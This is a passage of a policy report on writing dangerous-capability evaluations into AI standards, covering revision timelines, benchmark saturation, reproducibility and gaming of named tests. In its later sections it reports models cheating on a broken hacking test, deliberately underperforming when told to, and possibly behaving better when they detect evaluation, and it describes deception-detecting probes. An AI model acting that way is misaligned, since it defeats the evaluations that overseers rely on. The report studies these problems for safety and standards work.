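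Abdu and Jacobs object to standards bodies simply approving the evaluations companies already use. In other industries, they argue, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, the evaluations have come first and replaced the agreement. They want policymakers to restore the usual order and to give a say to experts in each type of harm and to the people AI systems affect.

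For biological misuse, a committee would first have to agree on how much help from a model is too much, then look for a test that measures it. This would make it harder for a developer to define danger as whatever its own test measures. But a committee that stopped after the first step would still leave the choice of test to the developer.

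## How slowly standards are revised and how fast AI tests age

A committee that names a test in a standard has to notice when the test stops working, agree on a replacement and publish it. If this takes longer than a test stays useful, the committee has a good reason not to name one.

### From proposal to publication

Under the 2026 Directives, an International Standard can go through seven stages. ISO/IEC set a time for most of them:

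| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores a subject that may not be ready for a standard | Up to 24 months, then automatic cancellation |
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides so |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft, sometimes more than once | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
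| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

With one round of comments, the default periods for voting, commenting and publishing add up to 44 weeks. The paperwork in between can take another 48. The secretariat has up to 4 weeks to compile the comments and 16 to submit the draft for enquiry. After the enquiry vote, it has 16 weeks to prepare the final text, and the central office then has 12 weeks to send it out. The total can therefore reach 92 weeks, or about 21 months, not including the time spent writing the draft.

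Committees can go faster. The chair can skip the committee stage, and a draft that passes its enquiry vote without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. With both shortcuts and the shorter proposal vote, the fixed periods total 26 weeks. A lighter document, such as a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification, needs only one eight-week vote after drafting.

There is also a maximum development time. Since October 2026, the central office has had to cancel any project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO introduced this limit to impose "stronger discipline on project timelines".

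Time spent on interlaboratory testing doesn't count towards the 36 months. A committee that wants to name a dangerous-capability evaluation could therefore ask five laboratories to run the same trial on the same model, see whether their results agree, and fix the instructions if they don't, without using up any of that time.

### Changing a published standard

A committee can start revising a standard at any time, usually without a new proposal vote. If only one part needs changing, it can publish an amendment, which leaves the rest of the text closed to comments. An amendment goes through the same drafting and voting stages as a new standard, so the fixed periods total at least 18 weeks, with 12 for the enquiry vote and 6 for publication. A standard can have no more than two separate amendments, so a committee that replaced its test questions every year would have to publish a new edition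 every third year.

ISO and IEC cannot replace an outdated test more quickly by issuing a correction. They reserve corrections for mistakes that could lead people to apply a standard wrongly or unsafely, and they explicitly exclude information that has merely become outdated. That exclusion would cover test questions that were secret in January but widely available online by June.

Committees must also review their standards periodically, even if nobody has complained. Until now, most have done this through systematic review, a vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a document. From 1 May 2027, ISO will replace systematic review with "stability dates". The committee will estimate the year through which a document will stay unchanged, and must review it before that year ends. IEC's committees already chose such dates for their own standards, so their review periods varied by document.

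The old limits in the table are from the 2024 rules that ISO/IEC wrote for JTC 1.

| Document | Longest wait for a review, old JTC 1 rules | Longest stability period, 2026 Directives |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | 5 years | 5 years for a first edition, then up to 12 after each confirmation |
| Technical Specification | 3 years, with a recommended maximum life of 6 | Same as an International Standard |
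| Technical Report | No review | Same as an International Standard |
| Publicly Available Specification | Not listed | 6 years, then conversion or withdrawal |

The change lets committees go longer without reviewing a standard. A committee could publish one in 2028, confirm it in 2033 and not look at it again until 2045. Committees can now also wait five years instead of three before first reviewing a Technical Specification, a type of document ISO/IEC intend for subjects still under development. That is an odd deadline to relax for a subject like AI testing, though a committee can choose an earlier date.

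A committee can start revising a standard when a test breaks, without waiting for the five-year review, which is only the deadline for reconsidering the standard. People who oppose naming a test sometimes cite this review cycle, but how long a revision takes once it has started matters much more.

### The record of eight AI standards

The next table lists eight SC 42 documents and their status in ISO's catalogue in mid-2026. The last column gives the time from publication to the first recorded step towards changing each document.

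| Document | Subject | Published | Changes since | Months to first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terminology | July 2022 | Two amendments under way, neither finished | 22 |
| ISO/IEC 23053 | Framework for machine learning | June 2022 | Two amendments under way, neither finished | Under 40 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring classification performance | October 2022 | Revision under way | 19 |
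| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | February 2023 | None | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | June 2023 | Revision under way | 4 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | December 2023 | None | None yet |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Guidance on evaluating quality | 2024 | Revision under way | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC TR 24030 | Examples of AI in use | 2021 | Second edition in 2024, third under way | Unknown |

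SC 42 doesn't wait five years to mark a document for revision. It published the quality model on 28 June 2023 and marked it for revision on 31 October, four months later (ISO/IEC, 2023). It marked TS 4213, which covers ways to measure how well a model sorts things into categories, for revision about 19 months after publication (ISO/IEC, 2022).

Finishing a revision is harder than starting one. According to ISO/IEC, the vote on the draft second edition of the quality model had closed by mid-2026, but the 2023 edition was still current more than two and a half years after the decision to revise it. ISO/IEC also records that the successor to TS 4213 became a registered draft on 29 May 2026, 25 months after the committee marked the original for revision, and the draft still had to go through its enquiry vote.

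The terminology standard was particularly unlucky in its timing, because ISO/IEC (2022) published it on 19 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The project to add terms for generative AI began on 24 May 2024, according to DIN, the German standards body. The vote on the draft amendment closed on 18 November 2025, according to ISO/IEC, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. By then ISO/IEC had already started another amendment to the standard, on 26 October 2025, and the next day it registered a second amendment to the machine learning framework.

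These amendments mostly add definitions. Agreeing on what "generative AI" means is probably easier than agreeing on how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

The two documents that companies are most likely to use for managing risk have not changed since they were published. ISO/IEC (2023) published the risk management guidance in February 2023, and the catalogue shows no revision. ISO/IEC 42001 has not been revised either, and its text was 27 months old when Europe adopted it as a European standard on 18 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). AI models had changed enormously by then, but the standard contained no tests for them to make obsolete, because it tells organisations to choose their own.

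These eight documents are a small sample, and not a random one because they include some of the committee's best-known work, but the whole catalogue looks similar. Of 43 current publications, the committee had marked four for revision and was amending two more, and all six are in the table. The only superseded edition listed was of TR 24030, which contains no requirements.

SC 42 is also too young to have much of a record. Most of the revisions are unfinished, so their durations so far are minimums. Some are much bigger jobs than replacing a set of questions. The new version of TS 4213, for instance, will be a full International Standard and adds regression, clustering and recommendation tasks. In this sample, SC 42's revisions have tended to take two years or more. The sample includes no small, urgent amendment that everyone wanted, so it can't be used to estimate how long one would take.

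### Forty-one months in Europe

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, with a legal deadline of the end of April 2025. They missed it, and by October 2025 the draft on quality management, EN 18286, had still not gone out for public comment.

That month the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft did well enough in its public enquiry, the standards bodies would publish it without the usual formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

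One good reason to object to this is that an expert who had worked on a draft for three years could find it rewritten by a small group and get only a late chance to comment. Small organisations would probably suffer most, because they have fewer people to read six rewritten drafts at short notice. CEN and CENELEC point out that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, so they were limiting the role of people they had made a special effort to recruit. They replied to such objections that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

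The treatment of comments is a bigger problem for a standard that names a test. Suppose a national body finds during the enquiry that a test's grading instructions are ambiguous, so that two laboratories could give the same model opposite results. The committee could fix the instructions before the final vote under the normal procedure, but under the accelerated one it would publish the ambiguous version and start work on a corrected one. A vague sentence in a process requirement does less damage, because companies would interpret the requirement in their own way regardless.

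CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, about 41 months after the request.

EN 18286 took more than three years, even though it covers how a company manages quality rather than how a model must score on a test. This weakens one argument for leaving tests out, which is that committees can agree on general wording quickly, although a standard with named tests might have taken even longer.

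### The law that had to wait

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first duties would have taken effect.

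Late standards were only part of the reason the Act was delayed. In recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council write that the "delayed preparation of standards" helped make the compliance burden heavier than expected. They give equal weight to member states' delay in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking that companies comply. They also mention consultations in which companies and others asked for clearer rules. Even with a full set of standards, the duties would have been hard to enforce in August 2026.

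Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but if they don't, they must work out for themselves what the law requires and defend their answer to an authority.

More standards are on the way, and they depend on the ones that are late. In recital 21, the European Parliament and Council call on the Commission to request further documents "without undue delay" for companies that must follow both the AI Act and other product safety laws. These documents are supposed to build on the AI standards cited in the Official Journal, but only one had been cited there by mid-October 2026.

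Both sides of the debate can cite the postponement. Opponents of named tests can argue that if Europe had to delay a law while it waited for general standards, it should not ask for more difficult ones. Supporters can say that the committee now has an extra year or more, and that companies wanted the standards in order to know exactly what to do.

### How quickly AI tests wear out

Researchers call a test saturated once the best models all get nearly full marks, and contaminated once its questions or answers have leaked into training data.

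Scores on AI tests can rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. If scores kept rising at that rate, about 3 percentage points a month, agents would reach 100% in mid-2028, about 31 months after the index came out. A committee that had started writing a standard around the index the day it came out would still have five months left to reach the approval stage.

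Straight-line forecasts are crude, and the last few projects may be much harder than the rest. The index also measures paid work, which is only indirectly related to danger. Some tests developers have used to look for dangerous capabilities have become outdated even faster.

Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions that a team led by Stanford researchers released in August 2024. The best model at the time solved 17.5% of them without help. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks it was given, with up to 30 attempts at each. Anthropic also described its own set of cyber evaluations as saturated.

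Another example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024, partly to track whether models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its safety framework. In February 2026, the company said it would stop reporting scores on the test. Progress had slowed by then, but OpenAI had found that many of the remaining problems had faulty grading and that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

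Both tests stayed useful for about 18 months. If a committee had adopted either one on the day it appeared and revised its standard at the pace of TS 4213, the test would have been outdated before the draft was ready for its enquiry vote.

These are only two examples, and both concern computer skills, where models have improved especially fast. Developers also have an interest in deciding that a test is finished, because a company whose model scores 100% on a hacking test may prefer not to draw attention to the result. A test that is too easy for the newest models can still be informative about smaller ones, and most companies that adopt a standard will never build a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6.

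### When a limit stops working

Saturation also has a different effect when the pass mark is a maximum. If a standard required models to score at least 80% on a reading test and every model scored 99%, the test would be pointless because every model would pass. But if a standard allowed models to solve no more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, every model that scored 99% would fail, as the committee intended.

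The committee would then have to decide whether the models had become too dangerous or the tasks had always been too easy. Developers often use easy tests to rule out danger, because a model that can't solve beginners' problems is unlikely to break into a power station. If a model does solve them, it might still be harmless, so the developer moves on to a harder test. Under a standard that contained only the easy test, harmless models would fail along with dangerous ones. Companies would press the committee, with good reason, to raise the limit or drop it.

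Contamination can make a test overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. But a developer that knows the questions can also train its model to refuse those specific questions or answer them incorrectly. The model will then score below the limit but may be just as helpful to a criminal who words the request differently. A committee that keeps an old public test with a maximum permitted score should worry more about this second error, because nothing in the results would look wrong.

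### Which clauses age

The argument from durability is strongest against clauses at degree 5, which name a dataset and version. The two tests above lasted about 18 months, while SC 42's revisions have tended to take two years or more. An amendment completed in the minimum 18 weeks would leave a new dataset with more than a year of useful life. But the committee would have to amend the clause again about every 18 months, and 13 "no" votes out of 49 could block the amendment each time.

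A pass mark goes out of date as quickly as whatever it measures. A limit of "no more than 20% of the questions" depends entirely on the questions. A limit on how much better people with the model do than people without it can stay useful through several sets of questions, because it is closer to the harm the committee cares about.

Protocols at degree 4 should last longer than datasets, though not forever. In the beginners' trial, a better model simply produces a bigger difference between the groups. The trial becomes misleading if the comparison group's search engine starts to include a capable AI model, because both groups would then do well, the difference would shrink, and the model would look safer than it did the year before. A committee could prevent this by specifying that the comparison group must work without AI. It might still have to update the laboratory tasks every few years,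 but a five-year revision cycle suits those tasks much better than it suits a list of questions.

Kinds of method, at degree 3, barely age. People were attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses long before chatbots existed, and "expert red-teaming" will still be a sensible instruction when today's models are obsolete. SC 42 has registered a Technical Specification on red-teaming, which suggests that its members also expect the method to last. The revision of TS 4213 is consistent with this, since it appears from the scopes of the two versions to extend the committee's measuring methods to more kinds of task. By contrast, a benchmark from 2022 would now be no use for comparing the best models.

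Durability is therefore a good reason to keep question sets and the scores based on them out of a standard that a committee can revise only slowly. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a protocol, and no reason to avoid naming the danger, because a clause at degree 2 doesn't depend on any test and will make just as much sense in 2045.

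## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations can serve as standard tests

Even if a protocol stays useful for five years, it belongs in a standard only if people with no connection to the testers can rely on its results. AI evaluations meet some of engineers' conditions for a reliable test method much better than others.

### What a test method needs

Police breath tests for alcohol are a helpful comparison, because they also look for danger and set a maximum. They have five properties that a committee would want in any test:

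- *A defined quantity.* The device measures the weight of alcohol in a given volume of breath, not "drunkenness".
- *Repeatability.* Two readings of the same sample on the same device nearly agree.
- *Reproducibility.* Another police station with another device gets nearly the same reading.
- *Evidence that the score predicts the harm.* Researchers have compared drivers' alcohol levels with crash records.
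- *A justified pass mark.* Lawmakers use that evidence to choose a limit. Countries choose different limits because they accept different amounts of risk, but each can explain its figure.

Dangerous-capability evaluations come in four main kinds. A question set tests what a model knows. An agent task gives the model a computer, some tools and a job, such as breaking into a practice network. The third kind is expert red-teaming. The fourth is the human uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model, as the beginners' trial does.

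The table gives a rough assessment of each kind.

| Property | Question set | Agent task | Expert red-teaming | Human uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Clear: share of correct answers | Clear: share of tasks completed | Vague: depends on what the experts try | Clear: difference between two groups |
| Repeatability | Good with enough questions | Moderate; needs several attempts | Poor; experts learn as they go | Poor unless the groups are large |
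| Reproducibility | Good if laboratories share prompts and grading | Mixed | Poor; depends on who the experts are | Hard to establish, because repeating a study is expensive |
| Predicts the harm | Weakly; knowing is not doing | Fairly well for cyber attacks, less well for biology | Finds real weaknesses but can miss others | Best of the four, though with a harmless substitute |
| Justified pass mark | None agreed | None agreed | Hard to express as a number | None agreed, but the easiest to explain |

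### Repeated runs in one laboratory

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses each word partly at random. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the output more predictable, but some variation remains even at zero. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. When the same team compared versions of a system, the measured difference between them varied across identical reruns by a median of 14.4 percentage points, and by 32.7 at worst. The team chose not to publish its first test results because people tend to quote such figures as facts about the model.

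Results on agent tasks also vary between attempts, because one early mistake can ruin a long job. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government institutes ran together. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the European Commission's AI Office and Australia gave two models ten attempts at each task in two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and the easier Intercode. One model passed some attempts and failed others on 57% of the Intercode tasks, and the other model did so on 49%.

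This kind of noise is fairly easy to reduce. The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five, so a standard could require five attempts.

An average can still hide something important. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a measure called the intraclass correlation coefficient, which in its simplest form is

ICC = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance between repeated runs)

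A standard would have to specify whether a model's score is the average over all attempts or the share of tasks it solves at least once. Suppose one agent always solves the same 20 of 40 hacking tasks and never solves the rest, so its intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1. A second agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its ICC is 0. Both average 50%, but with ten attempts at each task, the first agent still solves only 20, while the second has a 99.9% chance of solving any particular task. The second agent is more dangerous because criminals can usually try again.

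Uplift studies are noisy because people differ so much. Suppose 20% of beginners would finish the laboratory work with a search engine and 25% would finish it with the model. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points either way, about three times the effect itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the evaluators would need about 1,100 people in each group. Counting the steps that each person completes would help, because it uses more information than counting who finishes. Even so, a trial of 100 people can detect a large amount of help from a model but can't enforce a fine limit.

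Red-teaming is hard to repeat because an expert who found a weakness won't search the same way a second time, and a new expert may never find it.

### The same tests in Singapore and Korea

The best evidence on reproducibility comes from Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea agreed on 12 office tasks, three models to test, the grading criteria and a fourth model as judge. Each institute built its own software and test environment and ran every task ten times per model. The tasks involved confidential information, such as a passport number or a note about suing a business partner, and the institutes checked whether the agent could complete each task without leaking that information.

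The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's set-up | Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that Singapore designed | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Six that Korea designed | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude from the results that reproducibility is difficult. Model B's scores on Singapore's tasks support this conclusion. With 60 runs on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 23 points. If a standard had required 50%, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

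The other five pairs are within five points of each other, which is respectable for a new kind of test run on separately built set-ups. Part of the remaining difference is because Singapore left out a few runs that hit its step limit. If it had counted them as failures, all its results on Korea's tasks would have been within two points of Korea's. The models rank in the same order in both set-ups, although the order changes on some other measures.

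Even if a standard compared each new model with a reference model in the same laboratory, the set-up could still affect the result. Model B led Model A by 42 points in Singapore and by 20 in Korea.

Leaking a customer's details is very different from planning an attack, so these figures may not carry over to dangerous capabilities, but the need to distinguish failure from safety probably does. An agent that never manages to send an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes had to track such cases separately. A hacking test has the same weakness. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. If a standard sets a maximum permitted score, a badly built test makes a model look safer by lowering its score.

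### How hard the evaluators try

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's abilities. The joint exercise varied several settings one at a time. Two prompts that were more elaborate lowered one model's average Intercode score from 67.5% to about 62%, though a statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from prompts. Removing a tool made little difference to the scores because the models found other ways to do the tasks. But without its Python tool, one model used about 120 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

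Seah and colleagues also doubled the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt, which produced almost no extra successes. A committee that read this result in 2025 could reasonably have written a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt into a standard.

By 2026 that limit would have been badly wrong for the best models. One of UK AISI's practice networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and UK AISI found that no model could do it with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8% of its cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Success on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

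There may be no natural point at which to stop giving a model more compute in an evaluation. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose "log-linearly" with compute, with no observed plateau, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. If a model completes 10 steps of an attack with 1 million tokens and 14 with 10 million, it should complete about 18 with 100 million.

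A cyber capability score therefore means little without a stated budget. UK AISI still caps one of its test suites at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports, and it acknowledges that the cap limits the models' performance. A standard could base the budget on what an attacker could afford. A limit in dollars would also stay relevant longer than one in tokens, because the same money buys more computing each year, for attackers as well as testers.

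Prompts raise a similar problem. If every laboratory uses the same prompt, the results are comparable, but the prompt may work well for one model and badly for another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from ten governments' testing bodies, recommends always keeping the grading the same but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to measure a model's best performance. This is sensible advice for measuring danger, but it allows an evaluator who puts little effort into the prompts to get a low score.

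### From a score to a harm

Decades of crash records support the use of breath tests. No comparable records exist for biological attacks carried out with AI help, so the link between a biology score and an attack has to rest on argument. The argument is that an attacker would need certain skills, the test measures some of them, and the model supplies what the attacker lacks, but each step is open to dispute. Cyberattacks are common enough that researchers may eventually be able to compare test scores with what criminals achieve.

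Even a defined quantity, such as the share of hacking tasks a model solves, can mislead. Cybench and Intercode both measure hacking, but one model solved about two-thirds of Intercode and only about a tenth of Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected success more than the choice of model or any setting. If a standard had set the maximum at 20%, this model would have passed on Cybench and failed on Intercode.

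Grading is another source of doubt. The institutes also tested agents on fraud and leaks of private information, and the two AI judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards tasks a machine can mark. In biology, these tend to be multiple-choice questions, which are among the least direct measures of whether someone could grow a pathogen.

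Pass marks are the weakest point in using dangerous-capability evaluations as standard tests. To set one, a committee needs an estimate of how much harm goes with each score and a decision about how much harm is acceptable. AI companies have set their own thresholds, but the governments' guide excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

### What happens to a test with a name

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them afterwards. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

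Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the laboratory test because it followed a fixed, published pattern of driving. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on the road. Regulators kept the laboratory test, and the EU added a road test from 2017. The case shows that companies can cheat on a named test, but it also supports having one. Without a legal limit and an official way to measure emissions, critics would have had trouble proving that Volkswagen had done anything wrong.

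Naming an AI evaluation in a standard would create similar incentives. Developers would train towards it, though not always dishonestly. For example, a team that tries ten safety measures and keeps the one with the best official score will gradually fit its model to the test.

Leaks are harder to avoid once a test is famous, because people discuss it online. According to the governments' guide, familiarity with a benchmark's format can raise scores, as can familiarity with its questions. Evaluators can check for inflated scores by writing new questions of the same difficulty. A model that gets 70% on the old set and 50% on the new one has probably memorised some answers.

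Unlike Volkswagen's cars, models can also recognise tests without anyone having planned it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than the company's other recent models. This matters most for alignment evaluations, which examine what a model chooses to do, such as whether it obeys a rule when nobody seems to be watching, because a model may behave better if it suspects it is being watched.

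Suspicion alone doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic also used a more direct measure, which cheema discusses. Investigators examined the model's internal workings during simulated conversations, and in 43% of those conversations a judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. For three other recent models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

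Dangerous-capability evaluations are less exposed to this problem because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, although it could hide one it has. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026) reports that UK AISI found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Much more capable models have come out since.

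Models also sometimes cheat to get a higher score. UK AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert at the institute. The model did no damage, and the institute arguably learned more from the attempt than it would have from the test.

### Making a named test harder to defeat

Hidden or rotating questions are the obvious way to address leaks and narrow training. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has launched a programme called AITE that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But questions become harder to keep secret as they are used. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the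 questions there and needs a promise that the developer will not keep them. Hidden questions also don't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested.

Outside testers are less tempted than developers to choose flattering settings, but their results can still differ. The testers in Singapore and Korea were both independent of the developers, yet they disagreed about Model B. A standard could narrow such gaps by supplying the test environment as software that every laboratory runs unchanged, and by requiring new laboratories to reproduce a known result first.

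Minimum rules on effort and reporting may be the most practical of the three, because an auditor can check them even where experts disagree about the test. A standard could require evaluators to:

- make at least five attempts at each task, with a stated computing budget;
- test a version of the model without its safeguards, or justify leaving them on;
- keep complete records, including the model version and every setting;
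- report every run and the uncertainty in the result, not only the best figure;
- read samples of the model's work and report signs of cheating or of awareness of the test.

Most of these build on recommendations in the governments' guide, which uses "should" and is not binding. The guide also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one group of questions and calculate the final score on another, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score. For Cybench, which has 40 tasks, that is 8 to 12 tasks. If a model solved half of ten tasks, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way, so a named test that followed this advice would have to be much larger than many of today's.

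### What NIST and ISO/IEC have written so far

In January 2026, NIST released a draft for public comment, NIST AI 800-2, on how to choose an automated benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton researchers responded in *NIST benchmark reliability*, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should also make a model's reliability an objective.

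A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, describes statistical methods for calculating the uncertainty in a score, which NIST illustrates with 22 models and three benchmarks. In January 2025, NIST also released a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary guidelines for managing the risk of misuse.

ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Its first parts deal mainly with how to organise testing:

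| Part | Subject | Status | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing | Published November 2025 | Applies existing software-testing standards to AI |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Final draft, 2026 | Guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Registered April 2025, under development | Guidance on planning, running and reporting |
| 8 | Quality of systems that generate text | Under development; a working group has a draft | Requirements and guidance, including on safety |

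Under ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), an organisation identifies its risks and uses them to select suitable tests. The document contains requirements, and its normative references are two software-testing standards, one on test processes and one on documentation. Its contents list includes tests of data quality and of the model itself, but no test of whether a model helps with biological or cyber attacks, so a developer that follows the document carefully could still have to design its own test for help with biological attacks.

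Part 7, ISO/IEC's *Red teaming*, is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. It is meant to offer "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI system. Shared terms and a common structure should make red-teaming reports easier to compare, but no one will be obliged to follow the guidance. Part 8, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, builds on Part 7 and could go further, since it is meant to include requirements as well as guidance.

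### Which organisations should write the tests

Some researchers think standards bodies are right to stop at this level. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They concluded that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems and general procedures. In their view, business consortia and government AI institutes should write the detailed specifications for testing the newest models, because these groups work faster and employ people who build evaluations.

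A standard for a shipping container can give manufacturers all the dimensions and performance requirements they need. Roberts and Ziosi argue that advanced AI needs both a standard that sets out the evaluation process and a more agile organisation that supplies the benchmark.

The interviews suggest that who sits on a committee matters as much as the timetable. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. New members reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled. Some large technology companies were very active, but OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent, so committees lacked some of the people who know most about testing the newest models.

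Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first is for newer organisations to replace the standards bodies, as happened with the internet. But companies needed internet standards for their products to work together, and they have less reason to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. The second is for the standards bodies to rely more on their fast procedures. These would still be slower than a consortium and would weaken the careful search for consensus that gives a standard its authority.

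Their case study was fairness in language models, and countries disagree about what fairness requires. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. A committee should find it easier to agree on the harm from dangerous capabilities, because no government wants a chatbot to teach its users how to make biological weapons. It may still struggle to agree on the test and the pass mark.

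The proposed division of labour also needs a firm connection between the standard and the specifications. If the standard only requires developers to choose a suitable specification, they can choose the easiest one. MLCommons already has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that its links with the government institutes appeared weak, even though those institutes have produced much of the evidence on how to make AI tests repeatable.

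## Whether interpretability checks can be required

A model that hides an ability or an aim could pass a dangerous-capability evaluation, but an interpretability check might catch it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists pre-release audits for worrying tendencies among the things AI safety increasingly depends on. Whether a standard can require developers to look inside their models as part of such an audit depends on what interpretability methods find and how often they are wrong.

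### Training a lie detector

The simplest check is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it works) and gives a score for one concept, such as lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how to build a common type:

1. Give the model factual statements to complete, some after an instruction to be honest and others after an instruction to deceive.
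2. Record the activations at one layer of the model near the end of each statement.
3. Train the classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Run it on ordinary, harmless answers and set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of them trigger it.
5. Average the probe's scores over each new answer and flag the answer if the average is above the threshold.

A probe can miss lies or flag honest answers as lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing by coin flip would score about 0.5.

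Probes do well when researchers simply instruct a model to lie. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy above 90% on reasoning models but no better than chance on the smallest models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models and found that probes worked better on more capable ones, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 for the type described above.

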